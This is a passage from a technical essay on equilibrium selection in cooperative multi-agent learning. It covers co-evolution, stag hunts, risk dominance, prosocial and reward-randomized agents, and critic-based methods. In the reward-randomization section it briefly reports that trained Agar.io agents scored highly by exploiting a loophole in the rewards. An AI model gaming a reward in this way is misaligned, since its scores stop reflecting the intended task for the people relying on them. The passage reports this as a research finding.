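| 4 | 29.69% | 56.6 |
| 8 | 17.19% | 47.3 |
| 16 | 12.50% | 40.0 |
| 32 | 6.25% | 33.6 |
| 64 | 4.69% | 29.6 |

These averages describe only the first round from an even start. Wiegand ran the model from 5,000 random starting points at each width to estimate the basins. Every run ended on one of the two peaks, and the basin of the better peak shrank as that peak narrowed. The populations reached the better peak only if they started with some minimum share of the right parts.

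He then tested a real algorithm with finite populations. Each of the two populations had 100 candidates, which mutated at random. Each candidate's score was its mean payoff with all the candidates in the other population. The peaks were now 150 and 140 high, and $s$ took eight values from 2 to 256. For comparison, he also tested an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with 200 candidates, each encoding both $x$ and $y$. He ran each algorithm 50 times for each value of $s$, with 100,000 evaluations per run.

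Co-evolution's best results were significantly lower than the ordinary algorithm's at all eight widths. As the better peak narrowed, more co-evolution runs got stuck on the lower peak, including all 50 at $s = 256$. The ordinary algorithm's results also got worse, but the number of its runs that got stuck did not rise as sharply.

The better peak was large enough to find. At $s = 256$, the region above 140 covers about 0.06 per cent of the search space, so if the first candidates are spread evenly, about six of the 10,000 possible pairs in the first round should fall inside it. (The results Wiegand reports are therefore presumably averaged scores, not those of single pairs.) In most runs, the algorithm probably had good pairs from the start and lost them because their parts scored badly with the other partners.

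### What the robustness is worth

Wiegand calls the outcome *robust resting balance*. The populations come to rest at a Nash equilibrium, and they tend toward equilibria whose component strategies earn high payoffs with many partners. He concludes that cooperative co-evolution optimizes for robustness rather than the best possible partnership, though he concedes it isn't clear what this means in practice.

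He argues that such an outcome is desirable because real team members fail. A servo on a robot may break, for example, and a team that works only when everyone plays an exact part will then do badly. In the two-peak function with $s = 32$, a partner one step off lowers the payoff from 100 to 68 on the better peak, but only from 75 to 74 on the other. A partner two steps off lowers it to 1 on the better peak and 71 on the other.

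Even so, the lower peak is the better choice only if partners err quite often. With two-step errors, the partner would have to err more than about 26 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, the higher peak still averages 90.1, and the lower one 74.6. With one-step errors, the partner would have to err more than 80 per cent of the time.

The algorithm has no information about how often a real partner will fail. The variety among the random candidates in the first few rounds guides its search, so it may produce solutions far more robust than the task needs. Wiegand presented the link to robustness as a viewpoint for others to develop, and *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution* (Wiegand and Potter, 2006) later examined it directly.

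### Traps that no amount of time can solve

Co-evolution can also miss the optimum without any averaging. Wiegand's example is the trap function, which scores a string of $n$ bits by its number of zeros, except that a string made up entirely of ones scores $n + 1$:

$$\mathrm{TRAP}(x) = (n+1)\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i + n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i.$$

With eight bits, a string of all ones scores 9 and a string of all zeros scores 8. Changing a zero to a one lowers the score by one point unless it makes the string all ones.

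Suppose the string is split into at least four equal parts of two or more bits, with one population per part. Each population holds a single candidate and replaces it with a mutated copy if the copy does at least as well. Wiegand proved that this algorithm fails with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as the string gets longer.

The proof depends on how many parts contain zeros at the start. If two do, changing either one to all ones lowers the score because the other still contains a zero, so the algorithm rejects the change. It can succeed only if at most one part contains zeros at the start. With four parts of eight bits, that happens about once in four million runs.

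Updating all the populations at once doesn't help, since each offspring still has to perform well with the other populations' current candidates. Larger populations help only if their size grows exponentially with the length of the string. In smaller ones, strings of zeros take over before the right parts can be combined.

Long traps are hard for ordinary evolutionary algorithms too. But if a problem consists of many short traps, an ordinary algorithm can solve each one with a rare mutation that flips all of that trap's bits at once. Co-evolution can't do this for a trap that is split between populations, because no single population holds all of its bits.

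### Loss of gradient

Co-evolution can also stall when one population stops varying before the other has finished searching. Wiegand calls this *loss of gradient*. If all the right-hand robot candidates have become identical, the left-hand population can learn only what works with that one candidate. The remaining search space may not include the best partnership.

This can happen even with only one peak if the model includes *crossover*, in which two parents exchange some of their bits. Without crossover, all the starting points led to the top. When every pair of parents went through crossover, about 72 per cent did, and the rest stopped at neighbouring points. Crossover made populations converge faster, and a random start usually put one ahead of the other. When Wiegand gave both identical starting shares, neither converged before the other, but some runs still missed the top.

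Relative overgeneralization can occur without this imbalance. In the warehouse example, both populations changed at the same rate and still abandoned the heavy load. But the two problems can also occur together. Wiegand ran the real algorithm with crossover on a lopsided version of the two-peak function. The more lopsided he made the better peak, the more the two populations differed in how varied their final scores were.

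As a possible remedy, Wiegand placed each population on a 7-by-7 grid, where candidates competed only with their neighbours and met only nearby partners. The best results improved significantly at every setting. He attributes this to the limited speed at which information spreads across a grid, which keeps the populations in step. But each candidate also met nine partners instead of 100, and those nine may have been more alike than the population as a whole, so the improvement could have come partly from less averaging over ill-matched partners.

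### How far the model applies

The model's assumption of infinite populations strengthens the argument because it rules out bad luck and unrepresentative samples, which could explain a failure in a small population. *Novelty-Driven Cooperative Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2017) draws the same distinction. A misleading payoff function can trap an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, but in co-evolution the choice of collaborators can also mislead each population.

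Complete mixing is a stronger assumption, since real algorithms seldom test every pair. But Wiegand notes that the same equations describe the expected outcome when each candidate meets a single partner chosen at random, so testing fewer partners doesn't by itself remove the bias towards the broader peak. The equations don't cover scoring by the maximum, or the common practice of pairing each candidate with the best member of the other population.

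Wiegand found problems on which co-evolution beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, including some where the parts in different populations affected each other's value, and he did not claim that co-evolution can't optimize. On a function that mainly rewards unbroken runs of ones, it needed an average of 15,472 evaluations when the interacting bits shared a population and 15,559 when they were split across two. Interaction between populations did no harm here, but it does when it reverses the ranking, so that a part looks worse until the other parts match it.

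Later evidence from larger problems supports his caution. *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (Luke, Sullivan and Abidi, 2011) used eight test functions of 100 variables each, with a million evaluations per run. A single-population algorithm gave middling results on nearly all of them, and the best co-evolutionary versions did better. With a well-chosen way of pairing candidates, results generally kept improving up to 50 populations, even on functions whose variables interacted strongly. The researchers had expected the opposite and had no explanation for it. None of these functions was designed to combine a narrow best peak with a broad lower one, so the results don't conflict with Wiegand's.

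### When more partners restore the optimum

The model's pessimistic result depends on scoring each candidate by its mean payoff. Panait (2010), in *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, showed that co-evolution will reach the global optimum given the right settings and enough resources. The main change is to score each candidate by its maximum payoff over $N$ randomly chosen partners.

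*Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* sets out a proof that the populations converge on the optimum if each candidate's score is its best payoff with any possible partner, there is a single best combination, and parents are chosen by tournament (draw a few candidates and keep the best). If each candidate is tested with only $N$ random partners, convergence is not certain, but a large enough $N$ makes the probability of failure arbitrarily small.

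The warehouse game shows why $N$ may have to be large. If a share $q$ of partners lift, a lifter that meets $N$ of them has a chance of $(1-q)^N$ of meeting no other lifter. Using the original rewards, its expected best payoff is

$$10 - 16(1-q)^N,$$

and a carrier's is $4 - 10q^N$. When 30 per cent of partners lift, lifting comes out ahead with three partners per candidate. When 5 per cent lift, it takes 20, and when 1 per cent lift, it takes 98. This fits the finding of Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004), in *A Visual Demonstration of Convergence Properties of Cooperative Coevolution*, that a larger $N$ makes the optimum more likely but isn't much help from some starting populations. The same is true, they found, of biasing scores towards what a candidate would earn with an ideal partner.

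Those extra partners use up evaluations that could have gone into more candidates or more rounds. Luke and colleagues tested this trade-off by giving each candidate two sets of partners instead of one and halving either the population or the number of rounds. The second set did not help on the simplest function. It did help on several harder ones, mostly when there were many populations, but the gains were rarely large. The test used only two sets, far fewer than 20 or 98, so it provides little evidence about the large values of $N$ that the guarantee may require.

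The number of tries a candidate needs to meet the right partners rises steeply with the size of the team. Suppose 30 per cent of each population has the right part. For a better than even chance of success, a candidate with one partner needs two tries, while a candidate with four partners, all of whom must be right at once, needs 86. Gomes and colleagues report that techniques for escaping poor equilibria often became ineffective in their simulated robot tasks when there were more than two populations. They add that robot controllers need many rounds of fine-tuning in slow simulations, which leaves little room for trying extra partners.

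One way to reduce the number of evaluations is to test candidates against an archive of informative partners, chosen to produce the same ranking as testing against the whole population. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes such archives as potentially very small, but Gomes and colleagues note that the method's developers acknowledged that an archive could grow large and make evaluation computationally demanding.

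## Risk dominance, and why it is a different idea

Papers on multi-agent learning often explain a safe but inferior outcome by calling it *risk dominant*. Risk dominance differs from the similar-sounding ideas of relative overgeneralization and Wiegand's robust resting balance because it does not depend on how partners behave during training. The best joint policy can therefore be risk dominant even in games where learners miss it.

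Harsanyi and Selten introduced the idea in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which asks what players should do when a game has several equilibria. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player at least as much and at least one player more. Risk dominance compares what players would lose by deviating alone. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria. Writing $u_i(x, y)$ for player $i$'s payoff when player 1 plays $x$ and player 2 plays $y$, (B, B) risk-dominates (A, A) if

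$$[u_1(B,B)-u_1(A,B)]\,[u_2(B,B)-u_2(B,A)] \;>\; [u_1(A,A)-u_1(B,A)]\,[u_2(A,A)-u_2(A,B)].$$

Each side multiplies the two players' losses from leaving one of the equilibria. If the products are equal, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

The following stag hunt is slightly simpler than the earlier one because a hare is now worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
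|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting the stag together payoff-dominates hunting hares. But a hunter who deviates alone loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 3 at the hare equilibrium. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 for stag and 9 for hare, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant, so hare is risk dominant.

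The same payoffs determine how confident a hunter must be that its partner will hunt the stag. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $p$, the stag is worth $4p$ on average and the hare is worth 3, so the stag is the better choice only if $p$ is above 3/4. In symmetric games like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses each action half the time. Here that is the hare, which averages 3 while the stag averages 2.

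Larger groups need even more trust. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) sets up a stag hunt for ten language-model agents. Each agent gets 12 for hunting a hare, or 20 for hunting the stag, but only if all ten hunt the stag. With two agents, hunting the stag would be worth more on average if the partner hunted it more than 60 per cent of the time. With ten agents acting independently, each of the other nine would have to hunt it about 94.5 per cent of the time.

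### Two agents, two actions and one shared reward

This conflict between the safe equilibrium and the best one can't arise when two agents share a reward and have two actions each. Suppose the team gets $a$ at the better equilibrium, $d$ at the worse one, and $m$ or $n$ when the agents' actions don't match, depending on who does what. For both matching outcomes to be equilibria of the kind that interests us, $a$ must be greater than $d$, and $d$ greater than both $m$ and $n$. It follows that

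$$a - m > d - m > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a - n > d - n > 0,$$

and multiplying the two gives

$$(a-m)(a-n) > (d-m)(d-n).$$

The left-hand side is the product of losses at the better equilibrium, so the better equilibrium is always risk dominant. The mismatches are the same whichever equilibrium the agents start from, so a harsher penalty raises the losses on both sides.

In the two-action warehouse game, the products are 16 × 16 = 256 for lifting and 10 × 10 = 100 for carrying. If the team lost 1,000 instead of 6 for a mismatch, lifting would still be risk dominant, and it would still be the better choice with a partner that lifted slightly less than half the time. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example that fits this result. Two agents get 1 for matching on one action, $\alpha$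 for matching on the other, and nothing for a mismatch. Payoff dominance and risk dominance select the same equilibrium, and both switch to the other when $\alpha$ passes 1.

The stag hunt is different because a hunter who switches to hare loses only 1, while its partner loses 4. If both hunters received the sum of their payoffs, each would lose 5 from the same switch.

With two agents, then, the safe choice can differ from the best one only if the agents' rewards differ or there is a third action. The warehouse game with two light loads per robot has a third action, and both robots learn to carry light loads, even though lifting risk-dominates each way of carrying them when we compare two actions at a time, again by 256 to 100. In the climbing game, (a, a) also risk-dominates (b, b), by 1,681 to 1,369, but only about one run in six reaches (a, a).

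A third agent can have a similar effect. Suppose three robots earn a team reward of 7 if all of them lift, and otherwise 2 for each robot that carries a light load. Lifting together is best, since carrying earns at most 6. But if a robot's two partners choose at random, the team averages 4 when that robot carries and 3.75 when it lifts.

Relative overgeneralization can also be absent when the safe equilibrium is risk dominant. In the stag hunt above, a hunter whose partner hunts the stag 80 per cent of the time averages 3.2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so averaging favours the stag. But hare is still risk dominant, because the payoffs haven't changed.

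### Agents that value their partner's reward

If separate rewards cause the conflict, an obvious remedy is to make each agent care about the other's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested this at a time when deep reinforcement learning was just spreading to games of this kind. They trained each agent on

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

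where $R_i$ is its own reward, $R_j$ its partner's, and $\alpha$ its level of *prosociality*. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it weighs both rewards equally.

They proved that prosociality lowers the level of trust an agent needs before it hunts the stag. In the 4/3/0 game, the required probability that the other agent hunts the stag is $3(1-\alpha)/4$, which falls from 3/4 for a selfish agent to 3/8 for one that weighs both agents' rewards equally. When both agents use $\alpha = 0.5$, they have a common payoff, so the better equilibrium becomes risk dominant, as we would expect from the two-action result.

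Their more surprising claim is that changing one agent helps even if the other stays selfish. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each hunter starts with a random probability of hunting the stag and adjusts that probability in proportion to what the hunter would gain by raising it. In this game, the pair end up hunting the stag if the sum of their starting probabilities exceeds the sum of their thresholds.

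| Pair | Thresholds | Share of starts that lead to the stag |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 3/4 and 3/4 | 12.5% |
| One prosocial | 3/8 and 3/4 | 38% |
| Both prosocial | 3/8 and 3/8 | 72% |

As the prosocial agent hunts more often, hunting becomes worthwhile for its selfish partner too. The prosocial agent can therefore end up with a higher reward of its own.

Peysakhovich and Lerer first trained policy-gradient agents on a game with payoffs of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging, and a variable amount for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did badly when hunting alone had a low payoff, and making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both so. The gap in the table above is wider, so this result may depend on the payoffs and on how the agents started.

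A single prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone hunted the stag, but making one agent prosocial had little effect when every agent played with every other.

The researchers also tried a *weak-link game*, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and everyone receives an amount set by the lowest effort, minus a deduction for their own effort. Coordination on the highest effort stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. This game has six actions and five players, so sharing rewards doesn't remove the problem of averaging. If the other four choose at random, a player who raises their effort from 4 to 5 improves the group's result only when all four choose 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds.

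They then moved to games on a 5-by-5 grid, where agents had to learn from images of the board. In one, a plant was worth 1 point. A stag was worth 5 points to each agent if both stepped on it together, but an agent that stepped on it alone received a penalty. In another, called Harvest, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. In a third, called Escalation, each agent earned a point for every step they took together along a lit path. If one left the path, the other received a penalty that grew with the length of their streak.

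Generally, prosocial pairs did better and higher penalties led to less coordination. Making only one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but hardly at all in the grid stag hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what agents encounter while exploring randomly. Agents in Harvest often come across mature plants by accident. In the stag hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent, which usually meets it alone and learns to stay away. When the researchers made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it because they rarely stepped on it together.

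Prosociality also has drawbacks. A partner can exploit a prosocial agent if the game, or some part of it, is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than to a stag hunt. Adding another agent's reward to its own can make the training signal noisier and slow learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer also conclude that an agent does better by staying selfish if its partner won't adapt.

### Training on the wrong rewards

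Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, kept the agents selfish and changed the game they trained on. They began with a stag hunt that pays an agent 4 if both hunt the stag, 3 if it hunts a hare while its partner hunts the stag, and 1 if both hunt hares. They set the payoff for hunting the stag alone to −5, −20, −50 or −100, and ran a standard policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), ten times at each setting. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

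Tang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the probability that gradient ascent from a random start reaches the stag equilibrium. The bound is loose, since the sum-of-thresholds rule used above gives much lower probabilities for the same simple form of learning.

| Payoff for hunting the stag alone | Reliability the partner needs | Upper limit in the theorem | Share of random starts that lead to the stag |
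|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 85.7% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 98.1% | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

PPO doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the rule explains why ten runs would seldom be enough. At −50, it implies that about 3,100 random restarts would be needed for a 90 per cent chance of finding the stag.

*Reward randomization* avoids most of those restarts. It draws several random sets of payoffs, trains a separate pair of agents on each, and tests every pair in the original game. It then keeps the best pair and, if necessary, trains it further on the original payoffs. This works because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium of the original game, so once a pair has learned to do it under easier payoffs, neither agent gains by switching alone.

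The researchers put the chance of success after $N$ draws at no less than $1 - 0.6^N$, which is 0.4 for one draw. Counting the cases directly gives slightly less, 3/8. In a quarter of draws, the stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. In another quarter, both matching outcomes are equilibria, and half of the random starts lead to the stag. Even at 3/8 per draw, five draws are enough for a 90 per cent chance of success, however large the original penalty is.

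They tested the method on ten rounds of the stag hunt with a payoff of −50 for hunting the stag alone. Pairs trained on the original rewards earned a combined 20 points, the score for both hunting hares every round. Pairs trained with every payoff set to zero except the 4 for joint hunting averaged 74.76 out of a possible 80. Under other random payoffs, pairs learned to split up, one hunting the stag and the other the hare, and scored −470 in the original game. So each pair must be tested on the original rewards before it is kept.

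The results were less one-sided in a more complex game, a simplified version of the online game Agar.io. Players control cells that grow by eating smaller cells. Two players can trap prey more easily together, but either may eat the other. Standard policy-gradient training averaged 1.1 points, and the full reward-randomization method averaged 4.3. But training the same number of agents on the original rewards from different random starts, and keeping the best, gave 3.8, which matched reward randomization before its final round of training.

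When the researchers removed the penalty for being eaten, reward randomization scored 8.9 and the restarts scored 3.3. The best pairs earned many of those points by taking turns eating parts of each other's cells. The eater gained points and the other player lost none, so the high score came partly from a loophole in the rewards.

Reward randomization also assumes that designers can describe the reward with a few adjustable numbers. Tang and colleagues think this holds for most games that people design. Even then, the best setting could vary from run to run. In a grid game about hunting a monster, the same altered rewards sometimes produced a pair that chased the monster together and sometimes a pair that waited for it in a corner and earned less.

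### What later studies add

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses other payoffs and algorithms, so it extends these results without replicating them. Three of the newer studies use stag hunts in which neither equilibrium is risk dominant, because a hunter needs exactly a 50 per cent chance that its partner will hunt the stag. Their learners nevertheless show clear preferences, and those preferences differ:

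- *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports that three of its algorithms reached the stag equilibrium in all 30 runs, while the others were inconsistent.
- In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), pairs of standard AI learners settled on hares. Most other pairings, which included simulated humans with a psychologically realistic attitude to losses, settled on the stag.
- Gonzales and colleagues could move agents from one equilibrium to the other by changing how strongly they avoided risk. Very cautious agents hunted hares, and less cautious ones hunted the stag.

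When the payoffs favour neither equilibrium, the outcome must depend on something about the learner. The learning rule can also matter when hare is risk dominant. In a two-stage stag hunt in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents that made occasional but increasingly rare mistakes settled on hares, while a rule designed to find the best joint outcome led to the stag. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that an earlier family of simple learners can also end at the hare equilibrium, and attributes this to the loss an agent suffers when its partner deviates.

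*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the earlier experiments. It adds a correction to ordinary policy-gradient learning that accounts for how an agent's current behaviour will affect what its partner learns next. Hunting the stag now may teach the partner to hunt it later, so the correction usually favours the stag.

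The researchers ran both versions from the same 441 starting points on an evenly spaced 21-by-21 grid. Ordinary learners reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0 per cent of them, and corrected learners from 42.6 per cent. A stronger correction raised the share to 62.8 per cent. Correcting for the agent's own future learning made no difference, so the gain came from taking the partner's learning into account.

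The advantage didn't clearly carry over to neural networks. In a cooking game where neither cook can make soup alone, the median score was zero with and without the correction. The version with only the partner correction had the highest average because one run in 25 did extremely well. Ordinary learners scored above a low threshold in four runs.

### When hunting hares is the right choice

Both hunters would prefer the stag, but whether the hare equilibrium is a failure depends on why the partner is unreliable. If the partner will go on missing a third of the hunts because of faulty equipment, say, then hunting hares is the correct response in the 4/3/0 game, and training the first hunter better would not change that. With a penalty of 50 for hunting the stag alone, even a partner that fails once in 50 rounds is slightly too unreliable to make the stag worth hunting.

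But if the partner was unreliable only because it was still learning, the early randomness makes the agents more cautious than they need to be once trained, as in Wiegand's populations. Each hunter then gives up a point per round to guard against randomness that came from training itself.

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in a stag hunt, but by 1995 Harsanyi preferred risk dominance. Shcherbinin and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of values, since high payoffs, fairness and robustness can favour different equilibria. That is true in general, but a designer who controls both agents and can measure how often they fail can ask the narrower question of which action has the higher expected payoff. In the 4/3/0 game, if the partner hunts the stag 90 per cent of the time, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 3.6,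 compared with 3 for the hare.

Measures of robustness can obscure this comparison. Gonzales and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a grid stag hunt and then made one partner repeat a fixed action some of the time. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return dropped sharply. But the hare hunters started at about 20 points per team and the stag hunters at about 60, so a stag-hunting team could lose two-thirds of its return and still do as well as a hare-hunting team that had lost nothing.

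An agent that plays several rounds with the same partner may be able to learn what the partner does and adapt. Tang and colleagues trained such an agent against a mixture of the strategies that reward randomization had found. In ten-round games, it hunted the stag an average of 9.3 times with a partner that always did so. With a partner that always hunted hares, it still hunted the stag an average of 3.6 times, though the number varied widely. At 50 points per failed hunt, it would lose about 180 points on those attempts, whereas hunting hares in every round would earn it 10.

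## The same pull in policy gradients and learned value functions

Claus and Boutilier's learners used a small table of action values, but most deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. Some methods train a network to be the policy itself. Tang and colleagues' PPO agents were trained this way, and they rarely learned to hunt the stag. Other methods train a network to estimate values and derive a policy from the estimates. The average over partners appears in both kinds of method, but in different places.

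### The average inside the gradient

A policy-gradient method changes a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. For two agents that act once and share a reward, the expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{a_1}\sum_{a_2} \pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2)\,R(a_1,a_2).$$

Let $\theta_1$ stand for agent 1's parameters. Only $\pi_1$ depends on them, so differentiating leaves $\pi_2$ as it was:

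$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J = \sum_{a_1} \nabla_{\theta_1}\pi_1(a_1)\left[\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2)\,R(a_1,a_2)\right] = \sum_{a_1} \nabla_{\theta_1}\pi_1(a_1)\,Q_1(a_1).$$

The term in brackets is the same average over the partner's behaviour that an independent learner forms. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version for games with many states, where the long-run value of a joint action replaces the immediate reward. Each agent's update is still weighted by joint values averaged over its partners' current policies.

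Suppose the policy keeps one adjustable score per action and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for the score of action $a$ is then $\pi_1(a)\,[Q_1(a) - J]$, so the score rises if the action does better than the team's current average, $J$, and falls if it does worse. In the warehouse game with two light loads per robot, when the robots start by choosing at random, lifting averages −0.67 and the team averages 0.22, so the score for lifting falls. In one lift out of three, the partner also lifts and the result is 9.78 above the team's average, which pushes the score up. The other two are each 6.22 below the average, and together they push the score down by more.

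This gradient is exact. More data or a better estimator would only make the robots follow it more closely, towards the light loads.

Games with several steps add a further difficulty, because the long-run value of a joint action is the return expected if everyone keeps following their current policies. A good opening move therefore gets little credit if the partner can't yet do its part in what comes next.

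### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A *Markov potential game* is a game with states in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as any agent's expected return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Common-payoff games are the simplest case, because the shared return can serve as the potential.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos et al., 2021) proves that agents in Markov potential games reach an approximate Nash equilibrium if each follows its own policy gradient in small enough steps. "Global" here means that the result holds from any starting point, not that the agents reach the global optimum.

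In the climbing game, this rules out endless cycling and convergence to (c, c). But the theorem allows convergence to either (a, a), worth 11, or (b, b), worth 7. Which of the two the agents reach depends on the basins of attraction.

### A lone learner beside a cliff

A single agent can also learn to avoid a good action because of randomness in training. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* gives an example in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. The agent takes a random step 10 per cent of the time, so the shortest path, along the cliff's edge, is dangerous.

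An *on-policy* learner estimates the value of the policy it is following, including the random steps, and learns to take a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning, which is *off-policy*, values each step as if the agent will choose the best action from then on, so it learns the shortest path but falls more often during training.

The on-policy learner's caution makes sense while it still takes random steps. If the edge path saves four steps, for example, it is worth taking only when the chance of a fall is below about 4 per cent. The robots avoid the heavy load for a similar reason, but two differences make their problem harder to fix.

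A lone agent's random steps are its own, so as it explores less, the edge becomes safer and the shorter path starts to look better. But when two robots train together, one can stop exploring and its partner may still have learned to avoid the heavy load.

Off-policy learning removes the effect of an agent's own random actions but not of its partner's. An independent Q-learner updates its values as if it will choose its best action from then on, but its data still reflect whatever its partner did. Matignon and colleagues' agents in the climbing game were Q-learners, and most still missed the optimum.

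### Critics that take every agent's action as input

Many current methods train agents in simulation, where the agents can share information they won't have later. An *actor-critic* method trains a policy (the actor) using a learned value estimate (the critic). A *centralized critic* can take the full state and every agent's action as input. The critic is used only during training, so each agent can still act on its own observations afterwards.

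An independent learner's estimate of the value of lifting goes out of date whenever its partner's policy changes, but a critic with separate values for "both lift" and "only robot 1 lifts" can stay accurate. In the one-round warehouse game, a perfect critic would be the reward table.

But the gradient above already included the reward table and still led to the light loads. To update robot 1, the algorithm has to put some action for robot 2 into the critic, and that choice reintroduces the average over robot 2's actions.

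MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows how. It is designed for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and each policy outputs one definite action. The critic $Q$ then supplies a slope, which gives the direction in which a small change to that action would raise the value:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J \approx \mathbb{E}_{(s,\,a_2)\sim D}\left[\nabla_{\theta_1}\pi_1(s)\,\nabla_{a_1}Q(s,a_1,a_2)\big|_{a_1=\pi_1(s)}\right].$$

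Here $D$ is the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. Agent 1's action comes from its current policy, but agent 2's comes from the buffer, so the update averages over everything agent 2 did while the buffer was filling. Wei and colleagues point out that this is another way of averaging over the partner's actions, and that it happens even if the critic has learned the values of optimal play.

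The buffer may even be a worse guide than the current partner. In the warehouse game with one light load each, robot 2 might now lift 60 per cent of the time but have lifted in only 20 per cent of the stored rounds. With the current partner, robot 1 averages 3.6 for lifting and −2.0 for carrying. With the stored actions, it averages −2.8 for lifting and 2.0 for carrying. An algorithm that uses the buffer would therefore train robot 1 to carry, even though robot 2 now lifts often enough to make lifting the better choice.

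An obvious fix is to take the partner's action from its current policy, as the later method FACMAC does. This removes the out-of-date actions but doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) tested its own version of MADDPG, built this way, on a pursuit task with a penalty for hunting alone. It never learned to earn a positive reward. If the partner's current policy is to stay away from the prey, moving in still looks like a mistake.

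### Fifty runs on a surface with two peaks

Wei and colleagues tested MADDPG on a continuous function similar to Wiegand's two-peak function. Two agents each choose a number from a fixed range, and the pair of numbers determines their shared reward. The reward surface has one broad peak and one that is higher but narrow. Over almost all of the surface, the slope leads to the lower, broad peak.

They compared it with their own method, multi-agent soft Q-learning, which also uses a centralized critic but samples whole joint actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, much like the Boltzmann exploration in Claus and Boutilier's experiments. Each agent learns a distribution over joint actions, draws one, and plays its own part of it. When an agent considers a number near the high peak, it therefore pairs that number with a suitable one for its partner, regardless of what the partner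 chose in the past.

Both methods trained for 150 epochs of 100 steps. The soft Q-learners kept $\alpha$ at 1 for the first 100 epochs, which spread their choices widely. They lowered it to 0.001 over the next 15 epochs, which concentrated their choices on the best joint action they had found.

Over 50 runs, multi-agent soft Q-learning reached the better peak 72 per cent of the time, and MADDPG never did. MADDPG's true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, but the gap is far too wide to be chance.

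It is less clear how much of the gap comes from averaging over the partner. A single gradient learner that controlled both numbers would also climb the lower peak from most starting points, because the slope leads there. Unlike MADDPG, soft Q-learning searches the whole surface before settling and also matches each action with a suitable partner action. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, but it does show that giving the critic every agent's action isn't enough to close the gap.

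The game also has only one state and two agents. Wei and colleagues note that modelling every agent's actions becomes harder as the team grows, and that they had not yet worked out how to improve on 72 per cent.

### Building the team's value from separate parts

*Value-decomposition* methods learn a value for the whole joint action but build it out of one number per agent, which that agent can compute from its own observations. The simplest, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the numbers up:

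$$Q_{\text{tot}}(a_1,a_2) = Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_2).$$

When every joint action is equally common in the training data, the sum with the smallest squared error is the average reward of $a_1$, plus the average reward of $a_2$, minus the average of the whole table. Each agent therefore ranks its actions by their average reward with a partner that acts uniformly at random. In the climbing game, both agents would rank c first.

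This can go wrong even when cooperating carries no risk. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a two-step game in which agent 1 first chooses which of two games the pair will play. One always pays 7. The other pays 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does, so B is the better action whatever the partner does. The formula values both agents choosing B at 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5 instead of 8. A trained VDN estimated 6.51, so agent 1 chose the game that always pays 7.

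*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a more flexible rule. The team's value can be any function of the agents' numbers, provided it never falls when one of them rises:

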